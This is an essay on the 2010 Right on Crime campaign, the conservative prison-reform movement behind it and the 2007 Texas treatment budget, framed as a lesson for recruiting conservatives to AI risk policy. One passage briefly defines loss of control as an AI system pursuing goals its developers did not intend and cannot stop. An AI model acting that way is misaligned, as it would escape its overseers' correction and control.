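# Right on Crime's launch at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, and what it offers those recruiting conservatives to AI risk policy

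## The campaign, its setting and the question for AI risk policy

Right on Crime is an American campaign for conservative criminal justice reform. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a free-market think tank in Austin, launched it in Washington, D.C., on December 15, 2010, and still runs it. Right on Crime holds that states should judge prisons by their results and cost, like any other public service, and that prison can make nonviolent, low-risk offenders more dangerous. The campaign asked well-known conservatives to sign a short Statement of Principles. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, had signed before the launch, according to the media advisory in *TPPF launches 'Right on Crime' campaign* (2010), a post on the Texas criminal justice blog Grits for Breakfast.

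Some sources give other dates for the campaign. Its website traces the "movement" to 2007, when the Texas legislature paid for treatment and supervision instead of new prisons. *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015), a history that draws heavily on interviews with participants, dates the Statement to 2012 in its introduction but later dates the launch to 2010, which the advisory confirms.

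### Why conservative opinion decided prison policy

From the 1960s to the 1990s, Republicans won elections by promising harsher punishment. Dagan and Teles trace this strategy to voters' view, since the New Deal of the 1930s, of the Democrats as the party of the working and middle classes. Republicans needed another way to divide the electorate, and they found it in public disorder. The homicide rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, riots broke out in the cities, and civil rights, campus protest and feminism made many voters anxious. Conservative leaders promised to support police and prison guards against "elite" liberals, in language that Dagan and Teles call racially tinged and that conflated political protest with violent crime.

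By the 1980s even liberal Democrats were supporting punitive drug laws. In the 1992 presidential campaign George H. W. Bush advertised his record in the drug war, and Bill Clinton flew home to Arkansas to oversee the execution of a mentally disabled man. Two years later the Clinton administration and its allies in Congress passed a sweeping crime bill, and Joe Biden, then a senator, said the Democrats' aim was to "lock Willie Horton up in jail". Horton was a convicted murderer who had committed more violent crimes while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison, and Republicans had used his case against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in the 1988 election. The number of Americans behind bars eventually reached 2.3 million.

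Both parties had built the prisons, but for different reasons, according to Dagan and Teles. Liberal politicians mainly feared losing elections, while conservatives believed that "prison works". A Democrat could therefore drop the position once Republicans stopped attacking him for it, but could not safely drop it first. Activists in Texas noticed this after Republicans took the state House in 2003. They observed in a strategy paper that Republican leaders could adopt reformist positions on criminal justice, while Democrats avoided them for fear of being called "soft on crime". Adam Gelb, who directed criminal justice work at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation, said that "conservatives hold the cards on this issue." This was a funder's working rule and not a finding, though the Democratic votes of the 1980s and 1990s fit it well.

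By 2010 the electoral reasons for being tough on crime had weakened. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, and after September 11, 2001, voters worried more about terrorism. Republicans now governed most southern states, where they no longer needed the issue to win and had to fund the prisons themselves. Younger Republican politicians distrusted government spending and saw little reason to exempt corrections. The launch came six weeks after an election that gave Republicans new majorities in 19 state legislatures. TPPF mentioned this in its advisory, and an attendee from the American Civil Liberties Union repeated it in the ACLU's *The New Politics of Criminal Justice Reform* (2010).

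The liberal visitor and the conservative hosts wanted fewer people in prison for different reasons. Liberals tended to see mass incarceration as a product of structural racism, while conservatives saw it as big government out of control and stressed that offenders could find redemption. Dagan and Teles call this kind of agreement transpartisan, meaning that each side reaches the same policy from its own principles without moving to the center.

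### The organizations behind the launch

The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) is a nonprofit free-market think tank that studies Texas's laws and budget and argues for limited government to the state's legislators. According to a resolution the Texas Legislature took up in 2009 for TPPF's twentieth anniversary, a small group of Texans founded it in San Antonio in 1989 and modeled it on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. They started with education and tort reform (limits on civil lawsuits) and later added taxes and public spending. Individuals, foundations and corporations fund the work, and TPPF accepts no government money, according to its *About Us* page.

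TPPF had argued for smaller government for sixteen years when it created a position for a criminal justice analyst in 2005. That record made its views on prisons hard to dismiss as liberal, although some people tried. One reader of the Grits for Breakfast post complained that TPPF was "hardly conservative when it comes to criminal justice issues".

Most states have a think tank of this type, and the State Policy Network links them. The network counts 64 affiliates and more than 100 national partners. It admits affiliates by invitation only, and they must focus on free-market solutions, refuse government funding and stay out of party politics. It offers them training, coaching and contact with one another, but does not direct their work. Right on Crime benefited mainly from the contact. Marc Levin, TPPF's criminal justice analyst, presented the Texas reform at one of the network's conferences,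 then traveled to Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina to explain it to colleagues and legislators.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) dates its founding to 1973 and says that its members make up almost a quarter of all state lawmakers. They meet with business leaders to write model policies, which members can introduce as bills in their own states. State legislators often have little staff, and Dagan and Teles describe ALEC as the place where those legislators learn which position on an issue counts as conservative. In the 1990s ALEC promoted "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences for a third offense. By 2015 it was distributing model bills based on Pew's recommendations for reducing prison populations.

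The launch took place at the headquarters of Americans for Tax Reform, a group with no obvious connection to prisons. Grover Norquist founded it in 1985 at President Reagan's request, and its main project is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, a written promise by candidates and officeholders to oppose tax increases. The group says nearly 1,400 elected officials have signed. In the Congress of 2021 and 2022, the signers included 175 House members and 44 senators, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Grover Norquist* (2023), a biography for a committee hearing. Norquist also chairs the Wednesday Meeting, a weekly gathering of more than 150 people in Washington. By supporting prison reform, he assured Republican legislators that voting for it would not damage their standing as conservatives. David Keene of the American Conservative Union, another long-established group, sat beside him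 at the launch and gave the same assurance.

### AI risk and its shortage of conservatives

AI risk is the possibility of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, through misuse or loss of control. An example of misuse is a group building a weapon with an AI system's help. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop it. Arnold and Toner (2024) write in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that for decades only "a handful of bloggers, academics, and autodidacts" took AI risk seriously, but that by 2024 technology executives were warning about superweapons made with AI.

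The definition leaves out lost jobs, cheating in schools and romantic attachment to chatbots. These can be easier to raise with conservatives than catastrophe is. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) is the text of a speech to about 1,200 people from the nationalist wing of the American right. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, began with human extinction. He then remarked that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about it and spent most of the speech on education, work, marriage and religion.

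People who want to reduce AI risk cannot easily avoid party politics, because most of what they propose requires a government to act. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* lists regulation of computing power, export controls, liability for very rich companies and treaties with rival states, and argues that a movement with these aims must protect its credibility with people who do not already agree with it. In the United States, many of those people hold office. Miller pointed out in September 2025 that Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, while most advocates of AI safety leaned left.

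Staff at AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), came to a similar view from their own meetings with Republican lawmakers and congressional aides. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post published after the November 2024 election, they reported that over 98 percent of the alignment researchers and effective altruists in their survey did not call themselves conservative. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that supplies many of the field's workers.) They wrote that lawmakers listened when the speaker came across as a member of their own group and took time to explain the technical basics. They concluded that the field needed "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". Their evidence is thin, since they gave no count of meetings and named no bill or vote that changed.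 They were also asking for public money for the kind of research their company does, a conflict of interest they acknowledged in a footnote.

In June 2025, Brendan Steinhauser argued in Townhall, a conservative website, that conservatives should lead on AI security. He listed Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson among those who had already joined the cause. Steinhauser is an advocate, and the people he listed may agree on little beyond their alarm, but the list does show that the field's problem in mid-2025 was not a lack of prominent conservatives willing to speak.

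A conservative who joins the field also has to work with the people already in it. Miller's speech counted "Rationalists", the online community from which much AI safety research grew, among those who would put a machine in the place of God. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the forum where Miller posted the text, had expected to applaud an appeal to conservatives, but objected that listeners who believed this one would discount the people who understood the problem best. Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that anyone building such systems had to face moral stigma. Few AI safety organizations could hire people with an appeal like Miller's.

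### Signatories and policy talent

The signatories of Right on Crime are public figures who put their reputations behind its Statement of Principles. They draw no salary from the campaign and need not do anything further. Policy talent, by contrast, means the legislative staff, agency officials, think-tank analysts and advocates who do policy work for a living. They draft the bills, answer the objections of prosecutors and sheriffs, and are still working on the subject a year later. Captions in the campaign's brochure, *The Conservative Case for Reform*, identify Gingrich and the former drug czar William Bennett as signatories and Levin as staff.

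More than 90 people have signed the Statement over the years, while Right on Crime claims 14 policy analysts, researchers and legal experts. Signing the Statement commits a person to less than signing Norquist's tax pledge, which commits an officeholder to vote a certain way. Brett Tolman, a former federal prosecutor, is both a signatory and the campaign's executive director. In that role he has touched on AI, in a Fox Business interview about Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Right on Crime features the interview on its website.

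A letter on AI risk from twenty eminent conservatives would give a Republican senator some political cover, but it would not put anyone in the senator's office who could explain how an AI model works or check a draft bill for loopholes. AE Studio's staff were asking for people to do that daily work.

Dagan and Teles doubted that reformers in other fields could repeat what happened on prisons, above all where the goal is more regulation or spending. *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, a version of their history published as an essay in National Affairs, limits the approach to issues on which no core party constituency has an entrenched position. Most proposals on AI risk involve regulation, and AE Studio's alternative, a research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, involves a great deal of spending. But their doubt is about changing a party's position, and a Senate office or think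 tank can hire a conservative who worries about AI long before the party has settled on one.

The campaign collected signatures and may also have drawn people into staff jobs, which is therefore a separate question from whether it changed policy. Once Meese and Gingrich had signed, a young conservative could take a job in prison reform without seeming to have changed sides, and donors and employers on the right could pay for such jobs with less embarrassment. It is also possible that paid staff came first and that the signatures resulted partly from their work. Levin had held his post at TPPF for five years when the campaign began, so the campaign did not recruit him.

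## How a circle of Washington conservatives changed its mind on prisons, 1976 to 2010

Pat Nolan, a former California legislator who had served time in federal prison, gathered Right on Crime's best-known signatories while moving Prison Fellowship into politics. Nolan worked for Prison Fellowship, a Christian ministry to inmates that Charles Colson founded in 1976. Several of the signatories had been his friends or advisers on prison policy for years before the launch.

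### Colson's ministry

Colson had been an aide to President Nixon and spent seven months in federal prison for his part in the Watergate scandal. He became an evangelical Christian at about the same time and left prison believing he should help other offenders find the same redemption. Prison Fellowship sent volunteers to counsel inmates, support their families and hold religious services.

Conservatives in those years commonly believed that "nothing works" to rehabilitate criminals. Colson replied that Christians had to believe in redemption, and he denounced long sentences and barebones prisons as dehumanizing. Dagan and Teles write that conservatives saw this as an eccentricity for many years but could not dismiss it, because Colson agreed with them on abortion, gay rights and most other issues. By the 1990s he was a celebrity among evangelicals. Tim Dunn, the oilman who later paid for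 TPPF's criminal justice post, took up the subject after hearing Colson on the radio.

The prison visits may have changed as many minds as Colson's arguments did, because they introduced thousands of churchgoers to prisoners. Tony Perkins, a former prison guard who led the Christian conservative Family Research Council, told Washington Monthly that churches with prison ministries "begin the process of rehumanizing the criminal."

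Libertarians at the Cato Institute and the magazine Reason were attacking the drug war in the same period, but mainstream conservatives mostly ignored them. Julie Stewart, who had worked at Cato, founded Families Against Mandatory Minimums in 1992 and persuaded Congress to soften federal drug sentences slightly. "I didn't think it would be so hard," she said twenty years later. Conservatives may have listened to Colson partly because of who he was, but he also asked less of them. A churchgoer could visit a prisoner without changing any opinion about drug laws. Colson's own political work, through an offshoot called Justice Fellowship, languished because he was too busy with the ministry to run it.

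### Nolan's conviction and his new job

Nolan had helped build the prisons he later criticized. "I was very much the 'We need more prisons' type," he said. He grew up in a Los Angeles neighborhood where, he recalled, everyone in his family had been a victim of crime. He joined Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth group, and volunteered in Ronald Reagan's first campaign for governor in 1966. In the California Assembly, where he became the Republican leader, he supported the death penalty and harsh sentencing laws and was a leading sponsor of prison construction.

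In the 1980s, FBI agents posing as representatives of a shrimp-processing company offered to reward legislators who helped it get a state loan guarantee. Nolan voted for the bill, and in June 1988 he left a meeting with one of the agents carrying two checks for $5,000. One was made out to a Republican campaign committee. The other was blank, and he filled in the name of a party fund. He was indicted in April 1993 on six counts, according to The Marshall Project's profile of him, *How the Right got Religion on Justice* (2015), or seven, according to Washington Monthly. Nolan maintained that he had done nothing corrupt, but he pleaded guilty to one count of racketeering because a conviction at trial could have kept him in prison until his young children were in their twenties. He was sentenced to 33 months and served 25.

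Most of the inmates at Nolan's first prison were Black and Latino men serving time for fairly minor drug offenses. He had assumed that prisons tried to prepare such men for release, but concluded that they "were just warehousing them." His own case had convinced him that prosecutors could frighten people into pleading guilty. He remained a conservative and began to apply his distrust of government to the justice system. In a 1994 article for the California Political Review, he attacked that year's federal crime bill and asked conservatives why they expected prison bureaucracies to behave better than the tax authorities.

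He also began to lobby from prison. In 1995 Congress was reviewing a law that punished crack cocaine a hundred times as severely as powder cocaine, and Nolan used his telephone privileges to call Republican members. By his own count he helped win over 34 of them, then lost half when Janet Reno, the Democratic attorney general, endorsed the harsher penalties. Members had listened to him because he was a friend and a conservative, but siding with him now meant looking softer on drugs than the Clinton administration.

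Colson was looking for someone to revive Justice Fellowship, and mutual friends put him in touch with Nolan, whom they described as equally comfortable talking about God and dealing with politicians. Colson offered him the job in the spring of 1996, as Nolan was preparing to leave prison, and Nolan moved to Washington. Prison Fellowship already had 50,000 volunteers and a couple of hundred thousand donors whom he could ask to contact their legislators.

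### Sympathizers and converts

Nolan looked for allies among evangelicals who admired Prison Fellowship and among his old friends from Young Americans for Freedom and the Reagan campaigns. Several of those friends by then ran conservative organizations, and some already had doubts about criminal justice.

David Keene of the American Conservative Union thought conservatives had overreacted to what he saw as liberal sympathy for criminals. He also had a personal reason to care about prisons, since his son had received a ten-year sentence for a road-rage shooting. Richard Viguerie, who had pioneered direct-mail fundraising for the right, was a Catholic like Nolan and had long opposed the death penalty. Despite the Reagan administration's drug war, Edwin Meese worried that federal criminal law reached too far. He objected to making minor regulatory violations felonies, and he was an early critic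 of mandatory minimum sentences for street crimes.

Nolan gave these men a reason to act on doubts they already had, and he was a friend they could work with. None of them had to abandon a position to help him.

Grover Norquist did have to change his mind. In 1993 he wrote that crime might replace the Soviet threat in "the conservative arsenal", because Democrats could not be trusted on either. *Reforming Our Prison System*, a RealClearBooks excerpt from the book that Dagan and Teles later published as *Prison Break*, compares that article with a speech he gave in 2011. In the speech he told conservatives that spending more on criminal justice did not necessarily buy more of it, any more than spending more on schools bought more education. Norquist attributed the change partly to the people who had brought him the idea, including Keene, whom Nolan had hardly needed to persuade: "When Dave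 Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen."

Newt Gingrich started further from the reformers' position. In 1986, as a congressman, he circulated a memo proposing an assault on illegal drugs on the scale of World War II, with victory in three years. He attacked Michael Dukakis on crime in 1988, and in his 1994 campaign platform, the Contract with America, he promised to move money from social programs to prison construction. By 2010 he had joined the reformers. He said that Colson and Nolan had been "absolutely central" to his change of mind and had educated him over time. He gave The Marshall Project a different reason, the number of released prisoners who were soon back inside: "It's just stunningly stupid to have a system that keeps returning people to jail."

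Both of Gingrich's explanations can be true, but it is hard to tell from interviews what persuaded anyone, because a politician who has reversed himself has reason to stress the evidence and a grateful friend has reason to stress the friendship. The facts about reoffending had also been available for years. Gingrich was still campaigning for more prisons in 1994, five years after American newspapers reported that more than 60 percent of released inmates were arrested again within three years.

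At least one prominent conservative changed his mind on prisons before Nolan's circle formed. John DiIulio, a political scientist and longtime advocate of imprisonment, published a Wall Street Journal article in 1994 headlined "Let 'Em Rot". In 1999 he published another in the same newspaper, headlined "2 Million Prisoners Are Enough".

### Small favors and federal bills

Nolan usually asked friends for small favors before asking them to champion prison reform. He started by asking for advice, then perhaps for a telephone call or a written endorsement. Dagan and Teles say these small steps led to larger commitments. That is probably right, but the friends who agreed to make a call were also the most likely to agree with the cause, and there is no record of what happened when Nolan asked for a large favor first.

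He won over religious organizations in a similar way, through a series of federal bills. The first fight, in 1996, was over a proposal to limit inmates' lawsuits under the First Amendment. Prosecutors wanted to stop frivolous claims, and Nolan conceded that some inmate might demand steak dinners as a member of "the Church of Filet Mignon." But some wardens were refusing kosher meals to Orthodox Jews, and some prisons had banned homemade crosses as gang attire. Prison Fellowship's supporters raised these cases with their legislators, John Ashcroft and Edward Kennedy defended the inmates at a joint press conference, and the proposal failed. After the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal religious-freedom law in 1997, Prison Fellowship campaigned for a replacement, which Congress passed in 2000.

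Evangelicals could support a prisoner's right to worship without changing their views on sentencing. The next bill required them to consider how prisons treated inmates generally. Michael Horowitz, a veteran of the Reagan administration, wanted conservatives to take up humanitarian causes and proposed legislation against prison rape. Studies at the time suggested that as many as one inmate in five had been sexually assaulted. According to Nolan, Prison Fellowship's direct-mail firm "didn't want to touch the issue" for fear of putting off donors, but the volunteers agreed to campaign. Kennedy and Jeff Sessions, a conservative former prosecutor from Alabama, led the bill in the Senate. The Prison Rape Elimination Act passed both houses unanimously in 2003.

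The law did not come close to ending prison rape, as Nolan admitted. The Justice Department later estimated that more than 209,000 prisoners suffered sexual abuse in 2008. The law worked better as a way of building a coalition. It drew attention to conditions inside prisons and gave religious conservatives experience working with human rights groups on a subject other than religion.

Nolan then turned to re-entry, which meant helping released prisoners find work and housing and stay out of trouble. This was harder to present as a plain moral question, and it cost public money. Republican congressman Rob Portman sponsored the bill that became the Second Chance Act, and President George W. Bush endorsed the idea in his 2004 State of the Union address. George Soros's Open Society Institute managed a left-right coalition, which planned strategy and lobbied for the bill. It had no public name,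 so a conservative group could support a measure without joining anything. The coalition also settled a dispute over money for religious programs by leaving the subject out of the bill.

Bush signed the act in 2008. The Southern Baptist Convention and the Family Research Council were among the religious groups that endorsed Prison Fellowship's bills. Some of these groups also joined the fight over crack sentences, which Nolan had lost while he was in prison. In 2010 Congress reduced the sentencing disparity between crack and powder cocaine from 100-to-1 to 18-to-1.

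### The lunches

After Bush's re-election in 2004, Nolan attended a seminar in Richmond, Virginia, where conservatives discussed what to do with their larger majorities in Congress. Norquist and Keene each urged him to bring the factions of the right together on criminal justice. He began hosting occasional off-the-record lunches for libertarians from Cato, lawyers from the Federalist Society, religious conservatives from the Family Research Council and opponents of government spending such as Norquist.

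The guests discussed creating a commission to cut back federal criminal law, modeled on the one that had closed military bases in the 1990s, and having the judiciary committees of Congress review every bill that created a new crime. But they spent much of their effort on politics within the conservative movement. Keene said that they wanted to make reformist views known to the wider movement and "to make it in essence respectable", while restraining conservatives who were inclined to exploit law and order.

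In private meetings, a guest could try out an argument without having to defend it in public, and could learn which other conservatives had similar doubts. The factions had different reasons for coming, but all of them could object to an arrogant government that trampled on individual freedom. They also saw that saving money would appeal to state officials, though most of them had come for other reasons. Norquist regarded prison budgets as "pennies" beside federal entitlement programs, but he understood that for a state legislator they were "a huge lever."

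The others came to trust Nolan to settle questions of strategy. "If Pat says something, it's kind of the final word," Viguerie said. Nolan's friendships also helped put a reformer, his friend Michael Hough, in charge of criminal justice policy at ALEC, the legislators' network, in 2007. According to Washington Monthly, Nolan won ALEC's support for the Second Chance Act soon afterwards. When Marc Levin started Right on Crime, Nolan offered him his contacts, and the lunch guests were among the first people he asked to sign.

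### How identity vouching works

Dagan and Teles use the term identity vouching for what Nolan and his friends did. They took it from a 2005 article on the gun debate by Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and James Grimmelmann, as they acknowledge in *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015), their journal article on the conservative change of position. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that studies and trials cannot persuade committed partisans who see the findings as a threat to their identity. Someone they trust has to remove that threat first. In the prison case the process had four steps:

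1. Conservatives had come to regard toughness on crime as part of being conservative. They ignored evidence that prisons were failing, because it seemed to belong to liberals.
2. A few people whose conservatism nobody doubted reached a different view, often through religion or personal experience.
3. They persuaded other leaders of similar standing, mostly in private and through friendship.
4. Those leaders told the wider movement that the new position followed from conservative principles. Legislators could then consider the evidence without seeming to change sides.

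Nolan's lunches belong to the third step and Right on Crime to the fourth. Without the earlier steps, a campaign that published a list of famous names would have had to find people willing to be the first to take its position publicly.

Dagan and Teles conclude from this history that advocates most need a reputation for orthodoxy on other issues. Colson had earned his by opposing abortion, Nolan by decades of service, and Meese partly through his post at the Heritage Foundation. They also find that a conversion story helps, because listeners otherwise suspect that the other side has bought the advocate. Nolan's story might have counted against him, since a convicted politician who complains about prosecutors has an obvious grievance. But his friends had known him since his youth, and some had visited him in prison.

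Those friendships are a requirement in their own right. They got Nolan a sympathetic hearing from people who had not yet thought about prisons, and made them willing to lend him their knowledge and reputations. Patience is also required. Colson, Nolan and Stewart all took up prison reform when it was unpopular and accepted small victories for years. Dagan and Teles also observe that none of the major figures in the conservative movement for reform was an expert on sentencing or re-entry. They learned the subject, but their main work was to choose issues that would move conservatives and find the right words for them, and others had to supply the detailed policy.

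Even an ideal advocate can fail if the proposal threatens a core party constituency. Prison reform did not threaten one. Dagan and Teles call crime a "groupless" issue for Republicans, a term they take from the political scientist David Karol. Prosecutors, prison guards and victims' groups had influence, but less standing in the party than gun owners, Christian conservatives or small business. Action on global warming, by contrast, threatened the energy companies on which Republicans relied, so when some evangelicals promoted the issue to fellow believers as "creation care", the main conservative evangelical leaders defeated them.

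The history supports this theory less firmly than the neat sequence suggests. Dagan and Teles chose a case in which reformers had succeeded, and they relied heavily on participants' memories. Colson had been vouching for prisoners since 1976, yet the prison population kept growing for decades. Reason's reviewer objected in *Conservatives Against Incarceration* that *Prison Break* explains "how" conservatives changed better than "why". Prisons cost too much and often failed, and methamphetamine and heroin were sending more white people from rural, Republican areas to prison. Without such pressures, the reviewer argued, the same activists would have achieved little beyond speaking engagements.

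Dagan and Teles accept that falling crime and a more anti-government Republican Party were necessary. The disagreement is over how much the advocates added, and the failures before 1996 suggest that they added little until conditions improved. But budget pressure cannot explain everything, because Norquist, Keene and Viguerie had no prison budgets to balance and joined Nolan before the 2008 recession strained state finances.

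### Experiments on trusted sources

Too much else changed between 1976 and 2010 to isolate the effect of a trusted speaker from the history alone. Researchers can isolate it in an experiment by giving people the same proposal and changing only who appears to support it.

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), a set of four studies, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare proposal that was either generous or strict. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the proposal, they largely followed their own party, even when its position contradicted their usual beliefs. The party's endorsement also changed what they thought the proposal would do and which moral values they saw in it. The students denied that their party had influenced them, though they expected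 party endorsements to influence other people.

That result fits the fourth step of identity vouching well. It also shows that an endorsement can replace thought about a policy. Cohen's students did not become better judges of welfare when their party changed its position. Dagan and Teles, by contrast, describe endorsements as a way of opening people to evidence.

Kahan, Braman, Cohen and two colleagues came closer to the prison case in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010). They surveyed about 1,500 American adults on a proposal to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read arguments for and against the requirement from fictional experts, whose photographs and publications suggested either traditional, individualist values or egalitarian, communal ones. The researchers varied which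 expert made which argument. People with opposing values disagreed more when the experts took the sides participants would expect, and less when an expert who seemed to share a participant's values argued for the unexpected side.

An unexpected advocate of this kind resembles Meese or Gingrich speaking against mandatory sentences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a conservative messenger can reduce conservatives' resistance to an idea they associate with liberals. It is not an independent check on the theory, which Kahan and Braman had helped to devise. Participants also encountered the experts only in writing, whereas Nolan was dealing with friends of twenty or thirty years who could question him over lunch and ask what they would lose by supporting reform.

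Neither experiment measured whether anyone would take a job. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with an unexpected expert, but a legislative aide who moves into an unfamiliar field risks a career and needs a paid job with some prospect of another after it. Nolan already wanted to change the prisons when Colson hired him, and the job let him work on that full time. To learn whether famous conservatives help recruit staff, a researcher could advertise the same policy job with and without their endorsement, then compare how many qualified conservatives applied, accepted and were still in the field two years later.

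## The Texas prison-spending decision of 2007 and its results

In 2007 the Texas legislature faced a forecast of 14,000 more prisoners within five years. It put $241 million into treatment and supervision and held off on building prisons. Right on Crime later presented the decision as a conservative success, but TPPF was only one of several participants. Legislators from both parties worked out the plan with help from a national research group, and activists on the left had started the work several years earlier.

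### From Allen's drug bill to Perry's veto

Around 2000, a handful of activists at the ACLU of Texas began working with conservative legislators. Their first opportunity was a scandal in the small town of Tulia, where police had rounded up dozens of black residents on bogus charges. The activists lobbied for policing reforms partly by citing the biblical prohibition on bearing false witness. One of them, Scott Henson, who writes the blog Grits for Breakfast, came to know Ray Allen, a Republican representative, through disputes over surveillance after September 11, 2001, according to Dagan and Teles.

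Allen became chairman of the House Corrections Committee in 2003 and consulted Henson on criminal justice. He sponsored a bill to reduce basic drug possession from a felony to a misdemeanor, and the legislature passed a compromise version. Under a 2003 law, people caught with less than a gram of a drug received probation instead of state jail time.

Allen did not expect Texas to go much further without a financial emergency. *Examining the Texas Prison Reform Model* (Dunklee and Larsen 2015), a critical report from the University of Texas, quotes him telling a national meeting on corrections in 2003 that "nothing short of a 10 to 15 billion dollar crisis" would get people to discuss alternatives. Texas had a large budget shortfall that year, but the legislature closed no prisons. It cut probation, parole and treatment programs by 20 percent, according to a paper Marc Levin wrote for the Texas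 Public Policy Foundation (2010), and those cuts later helped to fill the prisons.

Levin's post at TPPF dates from 2005, when the oilman Tim Dunn funded it. That year Jerry Madden, a Plano Republican, succeeded Allen as committee chairman. Madden said Tom Craddick, the Speaker of the House and a fiscal conservative, ordered him not to build new prisons. Madden opposed abortion and gay marriage, and nobody doubted he was a conservative. He knew little about corrections. He teamed up with John Whitmire, the Houston Democrat who chaired the Senate Criminal Justice Committee and had helped steer the prison construction of the 1990s.

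Their first plan was to shorten the maximum length of probation. They reasoned that officers with smaller caseloads would supervise people better, so fewer probationers would end up in prison. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing objections from prosecutors. Madden then asked activists on the left and right to revise the plan together.

In 2005, the legislature restored money for probation. It also added $55.5 million per two-year budget for smaller caseloads and more residential treatment, according to *Texas Justice Reinvestment* (Fabelo, 2011), a briefing for state officials.

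### The choice in numbers

Tony Fabelo was research director at the Justice Center of the Council of State Governments (CSG), a nonpartisan group that advises state officials. Texas leaders asked the center in 2006 to find out why the prison population kept growing. Its analysts identified three causes, which they described in the CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment State Brief*:

- Courts were revoking probation more often. The number of probationers sent to prison rose 18 percent between 1997 and 2006, although the number of people under supervision fell 3 percent.
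- Treatment programs had too few places after the earlier cuts, and more than 2,000 people were waiting for one. Some of them were in prison or jail.
- The parole board was releasing fewer people than its own guidelines recommended. Had it followed them, it might have released another 2,252 prisoners in 2005.

In January 2007 the Legislative Budget Board, which forecasts the state's prison population, projected that it would grow by about 14,300, from 153,849 that year to 168,166 in 2012. The prisons were already about 3,000 over capacity, so the state would need 17,332 more beds. Both figures, rounded to 14,000 prisoners and 17,000 beds, appear in accounts of the reform and come from the same forecast.

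The budget was more complicated than the choice most accounts describe, between $523 million for prisons and $241 million for treatment. The table compares what the prison agency requested for 2008 and 2009 with what the legislature and governor approved, in millions of dollars above existing spending.

| Item | Agency request | Final budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treatment, diversion and related programs | 95.4 | 241.0 |
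| Temporary rented beds | 184.5 | 36.8 |
| Debt service for new prisons | 55.8 | 4.9 |
| Other operating costs | 187.4 | 174.0 |
| **Total operating increase** | **523.0** | **456.8** |
| Bonds to build new prisons | 377.7 | 233.4, if needed |

The agency's $523 million request already included $95 million for programs, and the legislature added about $146 million to that amount. It paid for much of the addition by renting fewer beds. The operating increase was only $66 million less than the agency had requested.

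The larger saving was in construction. Legislators authorized bonds for three prisons with 3,990 beds, but the state could build them only if the new programs failed and the Budget Board judged the prisons necessary. The board had not approved them by 2011. The CSG Justice Center calculated that, compared with the agency's request, Texas would save $210.5 million if it built the prisons and $444 million if it did not. Keeping the option to build probably made the package easier to support, since a legislator could vote for treatment without ruling out more prisons.

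This time Perry accepted the revised bill, which cut the maximum probation term for drug and property offenders from ten years to five. Other new laws limited parole officers' caseloads, expanded drug courts and rewarded counties that responded to probation violations with graduated penalties. Steve Ogden, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said the aim was to rehabilitate nonviolent felons "to leave room to incarcerate the violent."

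Dagan and Teles point out that the legislature made this change during a budget surplus, before the 2008 recession. Allen had thought only a financial crisis could bring about such a change. The surplus may have helped, because treatment programs cost money before they save any.

### What the money bought

The following list comes from *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009), the CSG Justice Center's follow-up assessment of the programs.

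| Program | Money (millions) | New capacity | Status in January 2009 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Outpatient drug treatment for probationers | $10.0 | 3,000 places | Funds distributed |
| Mental health treatment before trial | $10.0 | 1,500 places | Funds distributed |
| Drug treatment in state jails | $5.8 | 1,200 places | Open |
| Intensive drug treatment in prison | $21.7 | 1,000 places | Open |
| Prison treatment for drunk drivers | $22.2 | 500 beds | Open |
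| Residential treatment for probationers | $32.2 | 800 beds | 752 open |
| Halfway houses for parolees | $5.6 | 300 beds | 200 open |
| Secure drug treatment, mainly for probationers | $63.1 | 1,500 beds | 704 open |
| Short-term lockups for people who break supervision rules | $28.7 | 1,400 beds | 309 open |
| Transitional treatment after release from a program | Included above | 1,250 beds | 312 open |

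These programs account for about $199 million of the $241 million. The 2007 budget table also listed $15.9 million in other plan costs alongside 1,200 beds from the Texas Youth Commission, which ran the state's juvenile institutions. Legislators had the option of transferring two youth facilities to the adult system to expand prison capacity quickly, so the alternative to building prisons still included adding prison space.

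Many of the other new beds were also behind locked doors. *Tougher Than the Rest*, Prison Legal News' critique of the Texas reforms, quotes Madden as saying, "The dirty little secret is we built about 4,000 beds." Whitmire agreed that the facilities had razor wire.

The main difference from prison was the length of stay. Someone who failed a drug test on parole might spend about 60 days in a short-term lockup instead of returning to prison, so one bed could serve several people in a year. Fabelo estimated that every 100 beds in these lockups kept 268 people a year out of prison, after allowing for people who would not have gone there anyway and people who reoffended. The secure drug program lasted six months, and 100 of its beds diverted 73 people.

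### Results to 2011

The first results looked good. Between January 2007 and December 2008 the prison population grew by 529, compared with a forecast of 5,141. The number of parolees returned to prison fell by about a quarter, from 9,875 in the 2006 fiscal year to 7,444 in 2008. Over the same two years the parole board raised its approval rate from 26 to 31 percent.

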